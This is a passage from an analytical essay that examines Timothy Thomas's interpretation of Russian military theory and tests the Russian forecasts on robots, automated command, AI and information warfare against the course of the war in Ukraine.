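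His 2014 list of research tasks is perhaps the best evidence. He asked for forms of employing groupings, methods for their operations and, as a separate item, their optimal composition. If "forms" already meant organizations, he would have had little reason to ask for composition as well. The definition of military science quoted by the Jamestown Foundation also lists composition and organization separately from the forms of armed conflict.

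Thomas seems to have noticed the problem. His 2019 essay defines forms as "organizations, type of operations", which covers Naletov's list. But MITRE's summary of his longer report from that August again defines them only as "organizations". In his May paper on Gerasimov, he complains that very few Western analysts know what either term means and says they need to understand how the Russians might define them. He had been publishing definitions for at least two years by then, so he may not have considered the question settled.

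His original gloss has some merit. A new type of operation often needs a new organization to carry it out, and outsiders can see an organization more easily than a plan. The "strategy of limited actions," for example, depended on assembling a particular grouping of forces. General Slipchenko, whose idea of noncontact war influenced Chekinov and Bogdanov, thought that structure and the quality of command would matter more in such a war than the number or quality of weapons. But Thomas says Slipchenko may be the only Russian analyst to put organization first, so his view is weak evidence of what other officers mean by the word.

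The term "methods" raises a similar difficulty. Thomas counts weapons as part of methods, but Gerasimov tends to treat the two separately. In 2019 he said that military science must determine which future weapons Russia needs, and what research will validate the forms and methods of employing them. His 2013 speech also includes "nonmilitary methods", such as political and economic pressure, which weapons do not cover. *Advanced Weaponry and Russian Military Art of War* (Thomas, 2020) describes military art more broadly, as recommendations for applying "military and nonmilitary actions". This description can include sanctions and propaganda, but it sets almost no limit on what counts as military art.

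The territorial defense example reads differently depending on which meaning of "form" one uses. If a form is an organization, the Center is the form, and its modeling, simulation and decision support are the methods. On this reading, Russia had the form by the end of 2014 and tested it in the 2016 exercise, which is roughly how Thomas tells the story.

If a form is a type of operation, the form is territorial defense itself, carried out jointly by the army, other ministries, the security services and regional authorities. The Center is then one of the bodies that command it, and the methods are the ways of mobilizing industry, protecting infrastructure and coordinating the forces. On this reading, Kavkaz-2016 was a rehearsal of a form that Russia was still developing, which would explain Gerasimov's further requests. This reading fits the later speeches better and is closer to how Naletov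 and Gerasimov use the word "form".

The difference matters in practice because the US Army still teaches the terms. A training publication of September 2025 explains Russian planning through "Forms and Methods". An intelligence officer who has learned that a form is an organization will look for new units and headquarters, while one who has learned that it is also a type of operation will pay closer attention to exercises, where the Russians may be trying something new with existing units.

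## Robots, automated command and information weapons: the forecasts and the war in Ukraine

In the texts Thomas reads, technology changes war mainly through speed. His 2017 essay lists the effects but only sketches the reasoning, which seems to be as follows. Once sensors can find a target and pass its location to a distant weapon almost at once, two armies can fight without meeting, so distance matters less. An attacker can keep striking while its troops move, and the pauses between operations disappear. A distant headquarters can follow and direct a single strike, which blurs the division between strategy (the whole war), operations (campaigns by large formations) and tactics (the battle). Chekinov and Bogdanov, in Thomas's summary, add that there are no longer clear dividing lines between the two sides, that flanks are more exposed, and that an attacker can destroy vital economic facilities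 as never before.

They assign robots to reconnaissance, clearing mines, repairing weapons, building defenses, decontaminating ground, destroying enemy equipment and coordinating the operations of different branches. Most of this is engineering and support work that would otherwise put soldiers in danger, but coordinating the branches is a job for staff officers and takes judgment.

The two officers also insist that nobody will achieve anything in a future war without information superiority. This superiority can be technical or psychological, and a side can have one kind without the other. The psychological kind is harder to check, because it is easier to tell whether an enemy's communications work than whether propaganda has demoralized anyone. Some measures draw on both kinds. For example, the officers suggest that a defender could use an information operation to mislead the enemy about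 its readiness to fight.

### The forecasts of 2012 to 2018

Thomas's 2019 essay collects forecasts from about ten Russian writers. The most important ones are about the initial period of war. In 2012 Chekinov and Bogdanov expected an "aggressor country" to begin in peacetime with a large information operation and intense reconnaissance. Electronic attacks and fire strikes would follow, to disorganize the target's government and keep its leaders from rallying their forces. Thomas thinks Russia would "more likely" take the initiative in this way than wait to counter such an attack. He suggests Russia might prepare by planting viruses in infrastructure, recording the frequencies of an opponent's electronic warfare equipment and surveying undersea cables. He concludes that an information attack could end a war before it begins if it completely disabled command systems.

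In an article published after his death, Slipchenko expected "recce-strike and defensive combat systems" to clash instead of masses of troops. The strike systems resemble the loops of sensors and weapons that Russia later used in Syria. Kiselev made an odder forecast in 2017, of "behavioral" wars in which an attacker takes habits that people have acquired from their upbringing and culture, separates them from the situations that formed them, and uses them for its own purposes. He called this the weapon of tomorrow, but Thomas's summary doesn't explain how anyone would do it.

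Gerasimov's outline of a probable future war is more practical. Besides precision weapons, robots and strikes on the economy, he gave a special role to attacking the enemy's communications, reconnaissance and navigation. He expected drones that could both find and strike targets, and Russian systems to counter the enemy's drones. Thomas dates the speech to 2018, but his note mistakenly cites a 2017 issue of the Academy's journal. In January 2021 he places the same title in the second issue of 2018, and a month later he lists the 2017 speech separately, under a different title.

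In 2017, Kruglov and Yakupov ruled out a large-scale war and warned that it was dangerous to start a conflict without "a foregone conclusion of success".

### Artificial intelligence and robots in the later reports

Thomas mentions artificial intelligence only once in the 2019 essay, when he notes that Kruglov and Yakupov leave out both it and quantum computing. He says that such discoveries "may double forecasting difficulties", but he gives no basis for the figure. Chekinov and Bogdanov do include quantum computing among the new-generation technologies, according to Thomas's 2017 summary of their work.

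By January 2021, Thomas could report that President Putin had approved a national AI strategy in October 2019 and that the ERA Technopolis, a military research center on the Black Sea, planned to add AI to its fields. The Defense Ministry had also begun a project to develop neural networks for military systems. But Thomas found only one article in the current military journals with "artificial intelligence" in its title. It proposed using neural networks to make forecasts, a task that Kruglov and Yakupov had discussed without mentioning AI.

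A count of titles misses articles that discuss AI under another heading, as several on robots did. The count also went out of date quickly. In April 2021 *Military Thought* printed an article by V. M. Burenok on AI in future military confrontation, which Fink (2021) reviewed in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*. By 2025 there was enough Russian writing on AI for Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, to compare it with the Chinese debate.

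Robots had a much larger literature, which Thomas (2021) describes in detail in *Russian Robotics*. He begins by warning that robots may be getting so autonomous that humans are losing control of them. A few pages later he writes that full autonomy "appears to be a goal but not a current capability", which fits his evidence much better. In 2019 Russian developers still left the decision to open fire to a human with a remote control. The Unikum system could direct ten robots at once and send them to good positions, but an operator was responsible for attacking any target they found.

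The Russian authors he cites acknowledged problems. In 2015 the operator of a ground robot had to keep it in line of sight. According to a 2018 article, drones under warranty had failed at least 600 times in five years, and up to 80 percent of drone components were imported. Still, a 2017 article in the *Army Journal* forecast that robots would make up 30 percent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025.

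### From a journal article to a weapons program

At the end of the 2019 essay, Thomas writes that "an entire host" of weaponry is "apparently under development". His examples are ecological and ultrasonic weapons and those based on new physical principles, a Russian category that includes lasers, electromagnetic pulses and infrasound. His evidence is mostly journal articles. In 2012 Naletov listed climate, ozone, genetic and "ethnic" weapons, but as part of a call to "broaden the arsenal". Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote that unconventional arms "might" cause earthquakes and typhoons.

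Thomas returned to the subject in 2020, drawing on an article on geophysical weapons that three Russian authors had published in *Military Thought* the year before. They define these as weapons that set off natural hazards to damage an enemy. In theory, a small impulse applied where tectonic plates have stored a great deal of energy could release it as an earthquake or a tsunami. Thomas's summary mentions no device, test, budget or military unit. The more practical proposals are to use chemicals to produce rain that slows troops, and smoke and aerosols, which he says are not at all new.

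Such articles are good evidence of what officers are allowed to discuss and what they fear the Americans might build, but weak evidence that anyone in Russia is building it. A 2002 Russian article on nonlethal weapons, which Thomas also cites, included telepathy, telekinesis and clairvoyance, with the caveat that science had not confirmed them. Nor does an absence of articles show that a weapon doesn't exist, because a state with a real secret weapon has good reason to keep it out of the journals. Thomas admits that it is hard to tell how far Russia has got with nonlethal weapons, since most of the experiments take place in secret laboratories.

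The case for robots is much stronger than the case for earthquake weapons, which rests on articles alone. In August 2014 the General Staff approved a plan for using robots, a program to build them followed, and Russian forces tried several models in Syria. The Jamestown Foundation's study argues that Soviet military theory was "far from being purely academic", and the robots are evidence that the same is true of Russian theory today.

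Journals may be a better guide to how Russia fights than to what it is building. According to StrategyPage's *American Analysis of How Russia Fights*, a US Army team built a course on the Russian way of war from doctrine, military journals, exercises and recent campaigns. Students on the course planned a hypothetical Russian invasion of Ukraine shortly before the real one, and the curriculum "held up well". The team later published its observations of the war, which Donnelly, Ryan and colleagues (2025) compiled in *How Russia Fights*. The curriculum's performance is encouraging for Thomas's approach, though journals were only one of the team's sources.

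### The opening of the invasion

The plan for February 2022 had little in common with the forecasts. Chekinov and Bogdanov had expected ground troops to be used mainly in the closing period, but Russia sent them in on the first day. TRADOC's 2025 study describes an advance on five axes with logistics in place for only two, by forces at 60 percent strength. The aim was to remove the government in Kyiv, as Soviet forces had removed governments in Prague and Kabul, and to keep the Ukrainian army in its barracks. Airborne troops captured the Hostomel airbase, but the Ukrainian leaders they were after were not there.

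TRADOC adds that Putin's intelligence advisers reportedly sidelined the General Staff during the initial planning. If so, we can learn little about the General Staff's theories from the first weeks, because the people who held them did not write the plan. The first weeks do show how the planners used "past lessons", the last of Thomas's five elements. They drew on past operations, but chose two in which the other side had barely resisted.

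Russia did use cyberattacks. About an hour before the invasion, an attack that Western governments later blamed on Russia disabled modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. Yet Ukraine's government kept working and its army kept fighting, so the information attack did not decide the war before the fighting began. It is unclear whether the theory was wrong or Russia carried it out badly. Chekinov and Bogdanov had imagined closely coordinated information, electronic and air operations that left the enemy's leaders unable to respond, and Russia did not achieve that coordination.

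Poor initial planning cannot explain all of Russia's later failures. In a study of Russian military writing for CNA, a US defense research organization, Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez (2025) list failures that lasted for years. Russia could not win control of the air, mount effective offensives combining tanks, infantry and artillery, or keep control of the Black Sea against a country without a traditional navy. Its long-range strikes followed Gerasimov's advice to hit economic targets but did not break Ukrainian will.

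Most of the Russian authors whom Petersen and colleagues read nevertheless think the war confirmed their prewar ideas. They blame Russia's failures on poor planning and unexpected Western support, and look to AI, better uncrewed systems and new tactics to fix them. Petersen and colleagues call this a mixture of "confirmation bias and technological fetishism". That is harsh but mostly fair. The planning really was poor, but no war could disprove a theory whose supporters blame every failure on execution.

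### Attrition, artillery and drones

The theory was most clearly wrong about mass. Much of the writing on noncontact war was based on American campaigns against much weaker opponents, beginning with Iraq in 1991. *Russia's Way of War* (2025), from SCEEUS, a Stockholm center for Eastern European studies, points out that the war in Ukraine is between two armies at roughly the same technological level. Neither could blind the other and then defeat it from a distance. Chekinov and Bogdanov had wanted a short closing period, but by August 2025 the war had lasted more than three years, and TRADOC put Russian casualties at over 800,000.

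In 2017 two writers in the Russian *Army Journal* predicted that the need for artillery groupings would disappear, because a reconnaissance-fire system would pick the best available weapon for each target. Thomas reported this in 2020 without objection. According to TRADOC, however, Russia now plans an artillery division for each of its five military districts and is expanding from one heavy artillery brigade to five. The forecast of a battlefield without clear dividing lines also did badly, since the two armies have spent most of the war on either side of a long front.

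Kruglov and Yakupov rejected the prospect of a large-scale war, and by the narrow Russian definition of that term they have not yet been wrong. As TRADOC explains, Russian officers use it for a conflict between coalitions that requires full mobilization, and they would probably class Ukraine as a "regional war".

The forecasters were right about drones and electronic warfare. In 2017 Gareyev predicted a "strong electronic warfare element", and in 2019 Gerasimov called for the large-scale use of robots, "first and foremost" drones, and for electronic warfare against enemy drones. Task & Purpose, summarizing a US Army report, describes Russian forces using drones at every level, reportedly tens of thousands a month. Fixed-wing drones such as the Orlan-10 find targets and send their locations to artillery or to teams flying small attack drones. This is a small-scale version of Slipchenko's reconnaissance-strike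 system, used in huge numbers. He expected organization and good communications to matter more than quantity, but in Ukraine an army needs quantity as well.

The theorists do not seem to have expected how such systems would affect movement when both sides had them. Petersen and colleagues describe Russian writers discussing a "transparent battlefield", where troops who gather for an attack come under fire almost immediately. Noncontact weapons, which were supposed to make war faster, have helped to slow it down in Ukraine. The Russian writers have not embraced attrition as a way of war, and still want to restore rapid maneuver by enlarging the army and suppressing the enemy's sensors and strike weapons.

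The war in Ukraine may not conclusively show how these ideas would work elsewhere. TRADOC treats it as the best available guide to how Russia will fight, but cautions that it does not fully represent a war against the United States or NATO. Petersen and colleagues think a Russian force much like that of 2025 might well succeed in a more limited campaign, such as one in the Baltic.

### Automated command and battlefield AI

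Before the war, Russian officers wanted one automated system to connect everything. Gerasimov spoke in 2018 of integrating all strike and fire resources into "a uniform system". Another article from that year, which Thomas summarized in 2020, describes software that models a battle for headquarters from the brigade upward. The software predicts losses and the depth and pace of an advance, compares alternative plans, and is supposed to make decisions three to five times faster.

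TRADOC reports significant progress on automated command and expects Russian commanders to rely on computer calculations of the correlation of forces. But the tools that have mattered most in Ukraine seem to be simpler. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that uncrewed systems now carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions. Software that manages drones and connects them to the guns has therefore become more valuable than a complete command system. Civilian engineers and volunteers wrote much of this software. One product, Glaz/Groza, links drone operators directly to firing units and helps correct their fire.

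The 80 percent figure counts missions, so it can't be compared directly with the forecast that robots would make up 30 percent of the army's equipment by 2025. The prewar articles discussed armed ground vehicles such as the Uran-9 at length, but the robots that changed the war were mostly cheap, expendable aircraft flown remotely by human pilots.

AI has entered the war through narrow tasks. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), another Washington think tank, describes the Yolka, a Russian interceptor drone that homes in on another drone by itself after launch and destroys it by crashing into it. A Russian military blogger claimed that it had been in use since at least May 2025. The Yolka goes a step beyond the remote-controlled robots of 2019 because it finishes the attack without its operator, although a person still launches it.

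### Where Thomas's own reading went wrong

Thomas reported most of these forecasts accurately, so he is not responsible for all their errors. But he sometimes shared the theorists' excitement. In 2020 he described, in his own voice, a kind of conflict in which satellites would take over maneuver from tanks and cyber weapons would do more harm than bullets. Two years later Russia was fighting in Ukraine mainly with shells, drones and infantry.

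Thomas also favored new ideas in his selection. Kiselev had described two schools of thought about modern war, one relying on aerospace weapons alone and the other still expecting ground forces to seize territory in the end. The second fairly describes what Russia tried to do in Ukraine. Thomas includes it in his summary, but his conclusions are about the initial period of war, information attack and the danger of escalation to weapons of mass destruction. Someone using those conclusions to prepare for a Russian invasion would reasonably have worried about command networks, but perhaps too little about ammunition stocks.

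The most serious gap comes from Thomas's decision to leave Putin's guidance out of the 2019 essay. If TRADOC's account is right, Putin and his intelligence advisers shaped the invasion plan far more than the military theorists did. Putin and his advisers went ahead with too few troops and supplies for a long fight, five years after Kruglov and Yakupov had warned in *Military Thought* against starting a war without being sure of winning it.
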